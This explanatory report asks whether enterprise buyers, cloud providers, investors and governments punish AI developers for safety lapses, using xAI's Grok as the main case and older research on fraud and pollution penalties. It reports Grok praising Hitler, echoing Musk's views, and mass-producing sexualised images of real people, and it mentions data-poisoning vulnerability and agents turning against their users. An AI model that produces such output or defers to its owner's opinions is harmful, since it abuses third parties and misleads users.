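# Do business customers, cloud partners, investors and governments punish AI safety lapses?

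## The claim and the Grok test case

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) depend on more than the people who chat with their products. Businesses pay to build the models into their own software, cloud providers such as Microsoft rent out other firms' models alongside their own, investors supply the billions that training costs, and governments buy AI for civil servants and soldiers. A *safety lapse* is a public failure by a model or its developer to prevent harm, such as when a chatbot abuses people, private conversations leak, or a model is released without proper testing. After a lapse, each group has to decide whether to keep dealing with the developer. The developer's *reputational penalty* is whatever it loses because these groups treat it differently, not counting fines, damages and the cost of repairs.

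The claim at issue is that organisations punish lapses which the public forgets. There is a decent case for it. Take Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and that answers questions on Musk's social network, X. The dearest Grok plan cost $300 a month in July 2025, so a subscriber who left in disgust cost xAI $3,600 a year. About 55,000 of them would have had to leave for a year to match the contract, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave xAI that month. And users do not reliably leave. In January 2026, while Grok was flooding X with sexualised pictures of real women, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), an article for The New York Times. (He did not mention the pictures.)

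An organisation has more to lose. If a bank's assistant insults a customer, the customer blames the bank. The bank also has more bargaining power, since it can refuse a deal, delay it, push the price down or attach conditions. A *transmitter* is a party that does any of these because of a developer's bad reputation, turning that reputation into a lost or worse deal for the developer.

### Five premises

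For that cost to make AI safer, five things have to hold.

1. The buyer, reseller or funder learns of the lapse.
2. It cares, because the lapse threatens its own liability, its brand or the reliability of what it is buying.
3. It can act: it has an alternative, and the people who object have the authority to say no.
4. What it does costs the developer enough to matter.
5. The developer connects the cost with safety, and improves.

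The claim depends on five steps, which makes it less likely to hold than it looks. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

Business partners easily learn of a lapse that makes the front page, but they are less certain to care, and that depends a good deal on who gets hurt. *Counterparty harm* falls on those who trade with the firm, and *third-party harm* falls on outsiders. A company that uses Grok to summarise contracts suffers nothing directly when Grok insults strangers on X, so it may renew even if it finds the episode repellent. Concern for its own brand can still give a company a reason to care, as Microsoft has reason to know from its own chatbot, Tay. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, users goaded it into praising Hitler in under a day, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. NPR's *Elon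 Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) mentions this precedent.

A buyer that cares about safety still needs a rival product that can do the job. The people who object also need the final say, and they may not have it. In an *override*, staff review a product and advise against it, but a minister or chief executive buys it anyway.

Customers would find it hard to punish xAI. It brought in little revenue compared with SpaceX, and much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). A customer that shares an owner with its supplier is unlikely to leave over a scandal. But the same article describes xAI as carrying billions of dollars in debt, and a company with that much debt needs to keep the confidence of lenders and investors. They may therefore be a larger threat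 to xAI than its customers are.

The last premise gets the least attention and may be the weakest. A developer that loses a contract can decide the buyer was hostile, hire a lobbyist and leave the model unchanged.

### Reputation and screening

A buyer acts on reputation when they avoid a model because of what everyone has heard about it. Rejecting a model after testing it and disliking the results is *screening*, and the buyer would have made the same decision without any press coverage.

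The Pentagon's dealings with xAI provide an example of each, and both appear in a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. She quoted an NBC News report that xAI lacked "the kind of reputation or track record" that usually leads to lucrative government contracts, a judgement that anyone who reads the news could make. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that a classified review by the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, found security concerns with Grok that other models did not raise. People who had reviewed Grok inside government told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which manipulated or false data corrupts a model's underlying data sets. Headlines about Grok and Hitler would not have revealed this weakness.

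In practice, reputation and screening overlap, since a scandal can prompt a buyer to test a model. But they give a developer different incentives. A developer can repair its reputation by avoiding further scandal for a few months, but it has to improve its product to pass a test. When an agency rejects a model after testing it, the rejection is an effect of the earlier scandal only if the scandal prompted the test or changed the decision.

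### xAI and the two ways to buy Grok

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and released Grok that November, pitching it as the alternative to "woke" rivals. In March 2025 xAI took over X, so one company ran both the chatbot and the network it posts on. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. The AI unit was renamed SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in October, but most of the events relevant to this report happened while it was still xAI.

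The merger makes any investor reaction harder to detect. At the merger price, xAI accounted for a fifth of the combined company's value, so news that cut xAI's value by a tenth would lower the total by 2%, and a successful rocket launch could mask that drop.

An organisation can buy Grok directly from xAI or through a cloud provider. Since October 2024 xAI has offered an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its replies. Microsoft added Grok to Azure AI Foundry, its catalogue of models for developers, in May 2025 (Storyboard18, *Microsoft deepens AI bet, adds xAI's Grok to Azure AI Foundry*, 2025). A customer who buys there deals with Microsoft, which can add its own filters or leave the model out of the catalogue. A cloud provider therefore makes that choice for many buyers at once, including some who would never have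 considered it.

A business customer usually writes its own *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each exchange. xAI writes the instructions for the Grok account on X. A business buyer can therefore argue, with some justification, that the chatbot in the headlines and the model it uses are different products.

### July 2025

Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On Friday 4 July 2025 he told X users that xAI had improved the chatbot "significantly". That weekend xAI changed Grok's system prompt, instructing it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

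The posts appeared on 8 July. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in floods at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok's replies singled out the surname and used the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok answered Adolf Hitler. Asked why, it described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and sending them to camps, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), a review of Grok's record for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. Other users got it to write violent rape narratives. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group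 that had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", NPR reported.

xAI said the fault was live for 16 hours, starting at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. It would have ended at about 3 pm Pacific (6 pm Eastern) on 8 July. This fits Czopek's timeline, in which the Grok account was already calling its posts "an unacceptable error" around that hour. About an hour later, the account announced that xAI was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt the same day.

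On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday 11 July xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced" and gave a fuller account, which Engadget reproduced in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said that an update on 7 July had brought obsolete instructions back into use. Its engineers removed pieces of the instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies, and they blamed three passages, under which Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people, had to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and had to write human-sounding, engaging replies that did not repeat the original post. xAI said that together these passages made Grok put engagement above its values, so when a thread began with hate speech, Grok added more.

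That list omits the weekend's line about politically incorrect claims, which reporters and outside experts had mostly blamed. xAI had better evidence than they did, since it could run the experiments. The timing also supports its account, because the weekend line was in force before the late-night change of 7 July and the Hitler posts came after that change. But xAI also had an incentive to blame an accident rather than a policy. It removed permission to make politically incorrect statements from Grok 3's instructions but left it in those for Grok 4, the model it launched on 9 July, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Someone at xAI had also written the obsolete lines, so on either account the company let millions of people use a chatbot without checking what its instructions would do.

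A business buyer would care which story is true, because if a stray update broke the X account, the model for sale was sound. That reassurance lasted about a week, until xAI acknowledged two faults in Grok 4 on 15 July. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, recorded both on his blog. The model searched the web when asked for its surname and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that.

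### The other lapses

Grok had an earlier lapse in mid-May 2025, when it began answering questions about baseball and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. In the same week, it expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, bypassing its review process, and promised more checks, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It also promised to publish its prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Bad publicity had thus led to promises and a published prompt, but neither prevented the Hitler posts in July, less than eight weeks later. Microsoft listed Grok on Azure days after the "white genocide" replies.

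In August 2025, private Grok conversations turned up in search results because Grok's share button created a web page for each shared chat and Google indexed the pages. The BBC found nearly 300,000 of them, and Forbes counted more than 370,000, according to the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*. Of all Grok's lapses, this one hurt xAI's own users most directly, so it ought to have worried customers most. But a customer who left Grok over it would have had trouble finding a rival with a better record. Almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations had leaked in nearly the same way, and conversations with Anthropic's Claude did so more than once, as Fortune noted in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

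The largest lapse began in the last days of December 2025, when X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger and colleagues counted the images for The New York Times and also reported a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The research group AI Forensics published its own count in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

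| Who made the estimate | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models with manual checks | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million that Grok posted in nine days |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% sexualised, or just over 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |
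| Genevieve Oh | The Grok account's images over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January | 53% with people in minimal attire; 2% with people who looked 18 or younger |

The 1.8 million and 3 million figures differ largely because the Times counted only women, while CCDH counted men, women and children, including people in ordinary swimwear. CCDH's figure for children rests on 101 images in its sample, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' 2% instead covers young-looking people in any kind of image, with a Google model judging their age.

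X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and a week later barred pictures of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that by 13–14 January the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had dropped below 10%, but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit material. Thirty-five US attorneys general demanded proof that the fixes would last and said the images might have broken state and federal law, according to the Office of the Attorney General for D.C. in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*. Corporate lawyers notice that kind of liability, so January 2026 is in some ways a harder test of the claim than July 2025.

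### What the four groups should have done

If the claim is true, these episodes should have left marks, and the marks should differ from group to group.

If business customers punish safety lapses, they should have cancelled or paused their use of Grok, chosen a rival, or asked xAI for warranties. Grok's share of corporate use would then have fallen below its earlier trend after 8 July 2025, and buyers would have named safety as the reason. Cloud providers choose which models to offer their customers, so their response would be the most visible. They could decline to offer Grok (*exclusion*) or offer it with warnings, filters or restricted access (*conditional listing*). Microsoft held back Grok 4 for a time.

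If the claim is true, investors should have declined to invest, paid less than they paid for comparable developers, or made their money conditional on better safety practice. A funding round that closed at a higher price without such conditions would count against the claim, but only weakly if the price would have risen more without the scandal.

If governments punish safety lapses, they would be expected to have kept Grok off their purchasing lists until it passed a test. The early evidence is mixed. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, removed Grok from its plans but later added it back. The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI on 14 July, six days after the posts.

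If any of the four groups punishes safety lapses, its penalty should be heavier after January 2026 than after the leak of August 2025, and it should ease when xAI fixes the fault. If the penalty eases when xAI has changed nothing, something other than the lapse caused it. If the claim is right, xAI should also have changed how it tests and reports on its models. xAI later published safety documents, which would fit the claim if pressure from buyers was the reason.

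### What confuses the test

The most obvious problem is Grok's quality. A company may avoid Grok because another model writes better code, not because of Grok's July posts about Hitler. xAI also launched Grok 4 the day after those posts, so any comparison of sales before and after that week combines the effects of the scandal and the launch, which push sales in opposite directions. Flat sales could mean that nobody cared about the scandal, or that the new model attracted as many customers as the scandal drove away.

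Price also makes the evidence harder to interpret. GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates government-wide deals directly with technology companies, often obtains nominal prices, and an agency may accept a product for almost nothing that it would never buy at a normal price. A low price can even be the penalty, if a seller with a bad reputation has to discount more than its rivals. The only way to tell is to compare its price with what those rivals charged the same buyer.

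Musk's relationship with the White House also swung widely over the period. He and President Trump attacked each other in public in June 2025. By the time of the Hitler posts, Musk had launched a rival political movement, the "America Party", which FOX 13 Seattle's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X* mentioned. A federal agency that shunned Grok that summer might have done so because of the antisemitism or because of Musk.

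Six months later, on 12 January 2026, Hegseth announced at a SpaceX site in Texas that Grok would run inside the Pentagon's network. Malaysia and Indonesia were then blocking Grok over the undressing images, and Britain's regulator was opening an investigation. Hegseth added that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke", according to WYSU's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026), an Associated Press report. In October Musk agreed to rename the AI unit SpaceXSI after Trump began promoting "super intelligence" to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as KSL reported in *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*.

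SpaceX warned in the prospectus for its share sale that it might lose access to certain markets because of inquiries into Grok's images, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* adds lawsuits and an advertiser backlash to the list of risks. The filing also showed how Musk's politics and other outside entanglements could threaten SpaceX's government business, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Washington Technology acknowledges that such warnings are often boilerplate. They also describe only possible losses, so they are weak evidence that anyone had yet punished xAI.

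One way to separate the effect of safety from that of politics is to look at a developer with the opposite profile. Anthropic, a rival that stresses safety, insisted on limits to military use of its models, and the Pentagon excluded it. Another way is to look at buyers who depend less on the White House's favour. A private company choosing a chatbot for its staff can mostly ignore Musk's relationship with Trump. Once quality and price are accounted for, its choices are therefore better evidence of whether safety matters to buyers than a federal agency's are.

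## Reputational penalties in other industries

For decades, economists have measured what scandals cost companies. Sam Peltzman pioneered the usual method in a 1981 study of false advertising, and others have since applied it to product recalls, fraud and pollution. Most AI scandals are too recent for a comparable record, so these older cases are the best guide to which kinds of lapse drive customers away.

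### Measuring the penalty

Economists call the method an *event study*. It rests on the idea that a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so when bad news breaks, the price should fall by roughly what they think the news will cost. Some of the day's movement has nothing to do with the news, because the whole market rises and falls. The researcher therefore subtracts the market's return from the company's:

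abnormal return = company's return − market's return

Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value on the day before gives the loss in dollars. Part of that loss is simply the bill that investors expect the company to pay. The rest is the reputational penalty:

reputational penalty = abnormal fall in market value − expected fines − expected damages − expected repair costs

Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits that it has leaked its customers' data. Its shares fall 5% on a day when the market rises 1%. The abnormal return is −6%, so shareholders have lost $600 million because of the leak. If investors expect a $100 million fine, $150 million in damages and $50 million in repairs, these total $300 million. The other $300 million is the reputational penalty. It represents the customers who will leave, the discounts needed to keep others, and the higher interest lenders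 will charge.

Because the penalty is a remainder, any error in the expected bill makes the estimated penalty wrong by the same amount. If investors in this example expected $200 million more in damages, the true penalty was $100 million, a third of the estimate. The remainder also includes the effect of investors' other fears. If they think the company will lose a good chief executive over the scandal, the method counts that as lost reputation.

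An event study needs a traded share, which xAI did not have in July 2025. It also needs a clean date, a day when investors first learn of the lapse and learn little else that matters. Clean dates are scarce in American data. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo raise this problem about most earlier studies. A newspaper reports a rumour, the company confirms an investigation, prosecutors file charges, and the case settles years later. By then the share price has absorbed most of the news in small steps.

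Even when the date a scandal broke is known exactly, its effect on the company's share price is hard to measure. If a share ordinarily moves 2% a day relative to the market, an abnormal fall of 1% could easily be chance. Researchers therefore pool hundreds of cases. Averaging over 283 scandals shrinks the typical chance error to about 0.12% (2% divided by the square root of 283), so an average fall of 1% is very unlikely to be chance. The pooled results are good evidence about a type of scandal, but not about any particular one.

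### What fraud costs

Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington, has co-written many of these studies. He and John Lott published *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* in 1993. According to the University of Washington, the companies they studied lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, and fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of that. Karpoff and Lott attributed the remaining $57 million or so to lost future sales and higher costs.

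Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities brought for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Shares fell by an average of 25% on the day something first drew attention to a company's books, such as an admission of irregularities or the departure of its auditor. They fell another 14% when the company announced an investigation, and nearly 7% each time the authorities took a formal step. For the 384 companies with enough data, the abnormal returns on these dates added up to an average loss of 38% of market value, or $397 million.

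When a company has published false accounts, the part of the share price fall that merely reverses the inflation they caused must also be subtracted. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5% of the loss to this correction and 8.8% to expected legal penalties. They attributed the remaining two-thirds, about $265 million for the average company, to lost reputation. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was due to lost reputation.

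A few very large companies account for most of the dollars in these averages, and the median company lost only $21 million. The sample leaves out companies that the authorities never caught and investigations that they dropped. About a third of the companies filed for bankruptcy during the period, and some managers may have faked their accounts because the business was already failing. If so, investors were reacting to the failure as well as the fraud. But the companies that survived lost even more reputation, $3.83 for each inflated dollar, which is hard to explain if the result came mainly from companies that were collapsing anyway.

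The reputational loss was larger for companies that relied more on *implicit contracts*, the unwritten promises about quality or service that customers have to take on trust. This pattern would be expected if the loss reflects damaged trust.

Still, a share price reflects only what investors expect customers to do. *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), a CFA Institute digest of research on how customers respond to fraud, offers more direct evidence. Government fines cost the fraudulent companies an average of $1.89 million, and class-action settlements $11.72 million. Lost sales cost them $104 million in value. Higher spending on selling and administration cost a further $138 million, which suggests that disgraced companies have to work harder to keep their customers. An AI developer could pay a similar penalty even if its sales held up, because it might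 have to give bigger discounts or hire more salespeople.

The same research found that a fraudulent company's large customers lost market value too, which gives them a financial reason to care whom they buy from. *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime* (Alexander, 1999) found that when public companies faced criminal allegations, reports of ended or suspended customer relationships often appeared around the same time. The pattern extends to Britain, where Armour and colleagues found that financial misconduct cost companies nearly nine times as much in market value as they paid in fines and compensation.

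### Why polluters lose so little

Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, studied 283 environmental cases from The Wall Street Journal's index for 1980 to 1991. In one, a storage tank belonging to the energy company Kerr-McGee ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. The average abnormal fall in share price was 1.58% when the first report contained an allegation and 1.92% when it announced a charge or a lawsuit. Fines and damages averaged $9.43 million, and clean-up or compliance costs averaged $59.97 million. Together, these costs were about as large as the fall in market value, so almost none of the fall could be attributed to reputational damage.

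Karpoff and Lott returned to the subject with Eric Wehrly in 2005, using 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, shareholders lost 0.62% of the company's value on average, while the legal penalties came to 2.26%. Subtracting the legal penalties from the loss gives a negative reputational penalty, probably because investors had already expected some of the legal cost or underestimated it. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that share was still not statistically distinguishable from zero. Later researchers reran the analysis on the original cases and on newer ones, and found no significant reputational penalty in either set.

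The usual explanation for the difference between fraud and pollution is who gets hurt. Sears lost money after the discovery of systematic fraud at some of its car-repair centres, as did Beech-Nut after its apple juice for infants turned out to be coloured sugar water. Both companies had cheated their own customers, who could shop elsewhere. Karpoff and colleagues mention both cases in their pollution study and also describe a hypothetical electroplating firm that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. This harms people who fish downstream, but they never bought plating from the firm, so they have no business to withdraw. The firm's customers could leave, but the dumping doesn't make their plating any worse.

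Economists have drawn a general rule from such cases: markets punish companies far more for harming counterparties than for harming third parties. The gap appears in total losses, so it isn't just a result of subtracting the cleanup costs that regulators impose on polluters to estimate the reputational loss. The first news of false accounts cost a company 25% of its value in a day, while the first news of pollution cost less than 2%. Even if a quarter of the larger fall merely corrected an inflated price, the gap would be more than tenfold. Some of it may arise because firms that fake their accounts are often in trouble, while polluters can be perfectly healthy, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

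If customers and investors ignore harm to outsiders, the law has to deter it. A VoxEU column on the British research describes a recognition that wrongs against third parties need more effective sanctions. In the pollution cases, regulators and courts could impose fines and order clean-ups, so polluters paid something.

### Where the rule bends

False accounts directly harm investors, but the CFA Institute's figures show that customers pull back too. Presumably they reason that a company that lies to its shareholders may also lie to them. If so, customers care less about who was harmed than about what the episode suggests for their own future dealings with the company. Harm to outsiders could then also drive customers away if it revealed something about the product. For example, a customer who learns that a manufacturer falsified its pollution records might reasonably question its safety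 records.

The pollution studies suggest that customers seldom make this connection, or that investors do not expect them to. A more recent analysis of listed US companies, however, found lower long-run revenue after environmental penalties, even though share prices did not react significantly in the short term. If that is right, event studies miss a slow loss of customers. But the decline in sales may have caused the violations, since a company whose sales are already shrinking may skimp on pollution control.

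Defence contracting only partly fits the rule that companies face severe penalties when the victim is their customer. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, found that the penalty for defrauding the Pentagon depended on the contractor. Press reports of investigations, indictments and suspensions lowered share prices on average, but most of the losses fell on contractors outside the top 100, which lost market value and then government revenue. The share values and government revenue of the influential contractors barely changed. Contractors in the top 100 still had smaller falls in share price after the researchers controlled for company size, the type of fraud and previous offences.

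The government's dependence on its contractors could explain this, because it cannot easily find another company to build a fighter jet. Political influence could also explain it, because large contractors employ lobbyists and provide jobs in many congressional districts. The finding does not distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for AI.

The government rarely used its strongest sanction, which is to suspend or *debar* a contractor and so stop it from winning new federal contracts for a time. *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), examined 43 contractors. Sixteen of them had criminal convictions since 1990, for 28 violations in all. The government had suspended only one of the 43, General Electric's aircraft division, which received a five-day suspension after pleading guilty to diverting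 millions of dollars of US military aid.

A customer that keeps buying from a company can still change the terms of its contracts. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) studied 296 whistleblower lawsuits, filed between 2000 and 2012, that accused companies of defrauding federal agencies. The lawsuits gave the agencies new information on a known date. The paper used a *difference-in-differences* design, comparing the change in an accused company's contracts with the change over the same period at companies that had not been accused at that point. This removes trends that affect every contractor, such as a rise in the defence budget.

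The agencies kept buying as much as before, but they replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, the government covers the supplier's reported costs and adds a profit, so a dishonest supplier can overstate its costs to collect more. A fixed price removes that opportunity. Agencies bought less, by about 15%, only after an investigation had ended in a settlement.

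This seems like a sensible way to treat an accusation, since the government declines to prosecute most of these cases. It is also easy to overlook, because a researcher who counted only contract dollars during the investigations would have concluded that the agencies did nothing.

### Predictions for AI

Applied to AI, the rule predicts that a model's public hateful posts should drive away few business buyers other than those that would use the model with their own customers. If the rule holds, banks and retailers planning public chatbots should have avoided Grok after July 2025, while companies using it for internal work should have kept using it.

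Leaks of customer data should bring a far larger penalty, because a business that sends its contracts or medical records to a model is the likely victim, much like the customers of a fraudulent supplier. None of the studies above sampled data breaches, so this prediction extrapolates from fraud. The leaks at Grok's rivals may also have reduced the penalty for Grok by giving customers less reason to switch.

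If buyers penalise harm in general, xAI should have lost more business over Grok's undressing images in January 2026 than over the exposed chats in August 2025, but less if buyers care only about protecting themselves. The comparison is cleanest for buyers who had no plans to use Grok's image tools, because the images also raised the prospect of lawsuits for anyone offering those tools.

The defence studies suggest that government agencies will be lenient towards suppliers they depend on. An agency would probably keep its contracts with such a supplier but tighten the terms, perhaps by requiring extra testing or limiting which staff can use the model. It would be quicker to drop a supplier it could easily replace. In July 2025 xAI was new to federal work and had several established rivals, so it looked much more like a contractor outside the top 100 than one inside it. If the government spared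 xAI anyway, influence would be a better explanation than dependence.

In the whistleblower cases, agencies bought less only after a settlement. This suggests that an official finding against an AI developer would probably affect their purchases more than a week of bad headlines.

### Weaknesses of the analogy

The biggest weakness in the comparison with pollution is probably that AI buyers can learn about the product from the harm it does to others. A customer of the electroplating firm learns nothing about the plating from the chemicals in the sewer, but a business that reads Grok's posts about Hitler learns something about a model it might be renting, even if its own instructions to the model would differ from those on X. AI buyers may therefore punish third-party harm more than the rule predicts. They can also switch suppliers more easily than the Pentagon can, especially if they buy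 through a cloud provider that offers several models. But the same ease of switching lets a customer who leaves in July come back in September.

Other differences suggest a lighter penalty. Fraud is deliberate, and someone who catches a supplier lying has reason to distrust everything else it has told them. A chatbot's outburst looks more like a malfunction, which the developer can apologise for and claim to have fixed. A developer in a fast-growing market can also lose many customers and still report record sales. Its penalty is the growth it missed, which researchers have to estimate from its earlier trend or from its rivals' growth.

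The evidence is also old. The large study of false financial accounts ends in 2002, and nearly half of its companies were manufacturers. Their customers had no social networks, where news of a supplier's scandal can spread within minutes and be followed by news of other companies' scandals the next week.

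## Business customers

If the older cases are a guide, most companies will overlook a chatbot's insults to strangers but react badly to a leak of their own files. How companies buy determines whether the developer then loses a sale. A person can cancel a chatbot subscription in a minute, but a large company may spend months choosing a model, and several departments can stop the purchase.

### How a large company chooses a supplier

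Suppose a bank wants a model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. A team draws up a shortlist, usually of models that the bank's engineers already use or that its cloud provider sells. Many developers lose the sale at this point, and nobody has to give a reason. If a manager leaves Grok off the list because she remembers its posts about Hitler, xAI never hears about it.

The bank's security and privacy staff send the remaining candidates a questionnaire, which can have hundreds of questions. They ask who can read the bank's data, how long the developer keeps it, whether it trains models on it and how quickly it reports a breach. They also ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls over its customers' data, and for certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A developer can get both without an auditor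 testing its chatbot's answers. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages the risks of AI, but the auditor still certifies the company's procedures rather than the model's answers.

The bank's lawyers work out which laws the chatbot could break and who would pay. A lawyer who looked into Grok after January 2026 would have found that 35 attorneys general had written to xAI about images in which Grok undressed people. The lawyers then negotiate the contract, including the *indemnity*, the developer's promise to cover the bank's costs if an outsider sues. Developers often give one for copyright claims but are more reluctant to cover claims over other things a model might tell a customer. A bank that distrusts a developer's record can ask for a wider indemnity, or for the right to end the contract early after a serious incident.

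The contract also specifies what the developer may do with the bank's data. In July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that many companies were "paying twice" for AI because developers also get access to their customers' proprietary data, according to ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model*.

The bank also has to check its insurance, because some insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies. An insurer could charge more to cover a model with a bad record, as car insurers do for drivers with convictions, but it would need a history of claims for each developer, and little such data exists.

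Before signing a large contract, the bank usually tries the model on real work. Its engineers give the model old customer questions, check the answers and try to provoke it into saying something offensive or revealing private details. This trial is the main form of screening because it tests the model itself, while the earlier steps mostly examine the developer. But the developer can change the model afterwards. xAI's faulty update of July 2025, for example, went live overnight. A bank that wrote its own system prompt would have avoided that change, but it would still have relied on xAI for new versions of the model.

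The bank can reconsider when its contract comes up for renewal. By then its programmers have built software around the model, so a lapse has to be bad enough to justify the cost of moving. xAI's customers can reconsider fairly soon, because contracts for its API typically run from month to month or for up to a year, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its June 2026 share sale. Most businesses that were paying for the API when Grok praised Hitler therefore had a chance to leave by July 2026.

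These steps would catch some lapses more easily than others:

| Lapse | Where a buyer would most likely catch it | Why it might not matter to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts (July 2025) | Shortlist or trial | The buyer writes its own instructions, and the model may behave well under them |
| Private chats exposed in Google results (August 2025) | Security and privacy questionnaire | The fault lay in a share button that API customers do not use |
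| Undressing images (January 2026) | Legal review | A buyer that wants only text has little legal exposure |
| Missing safety tests | Questionnaire, if the buyer asks for a *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known risks | The buyer may prefer to rely on its own trial |

The exposed chats don't fit well with the counterparty rule, which predicts a heavy penalty for them. A company that used Grok through the API could reasonably say that its data had never passed through the faulty button.

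### Leaving, refusing and adding controls

A company that dislikes a developer's record can cancel its contract, refuse to sign one, or buy the model and add its own controls.

Outsiders can detect cancellations most easily, because the developer's revenue falls. Refusals to buy are the hardest to count, because revenue just grows less than it otherwise would. xAI had few business customers to lose in July 2025, so businesses could punish it mainly by refusing to buy.

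In October 2026, Nadella argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Companies usually manage insiders by limiting what they can access and recording what they do. Nadella added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

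Microsoft had already made a similar case in *Beware of double agents* (2025), which warned that some AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, could turn against the companies using them. A post on Microsoft's community site, *From "No" to "Now"*, argues that outright bans have failed because employees keep using AI where their employers can't see it. Microsoft sells both AI models and security software, so it benefits when customers choose controls over a ban, though that doesn't make the advice wrong. xAI now sells such controls itself, having launched Grok Bot for Enterprise in September 2026 with access controls, network controls and auditing tools, as Shubham (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers*.

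Controls do little to punish the developer, because the buyer pays for them. If a bank spends $1 million a year on a model and another $200,000 on monitoring it, the developer still receives its $1 million. The developer loses money only if the bank demands a discount or picks a rival whose model needs less monitoring. And a company that treats every model as a potential threat has little reason to prefer the developer with the better record. Nadella's advice may well make companies safer, but it also weakens the pressure on developers.

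### What buyers say and what they buy

Buyers say that safety matters to them. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for the 2024 edition of *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Asked why they changed models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. The "security and safety" category is unhelpfully broad, since a buyer who fears leaks and a buyer who fears racist output would both tick it. Buyers can also say they care about safety without acting on it.

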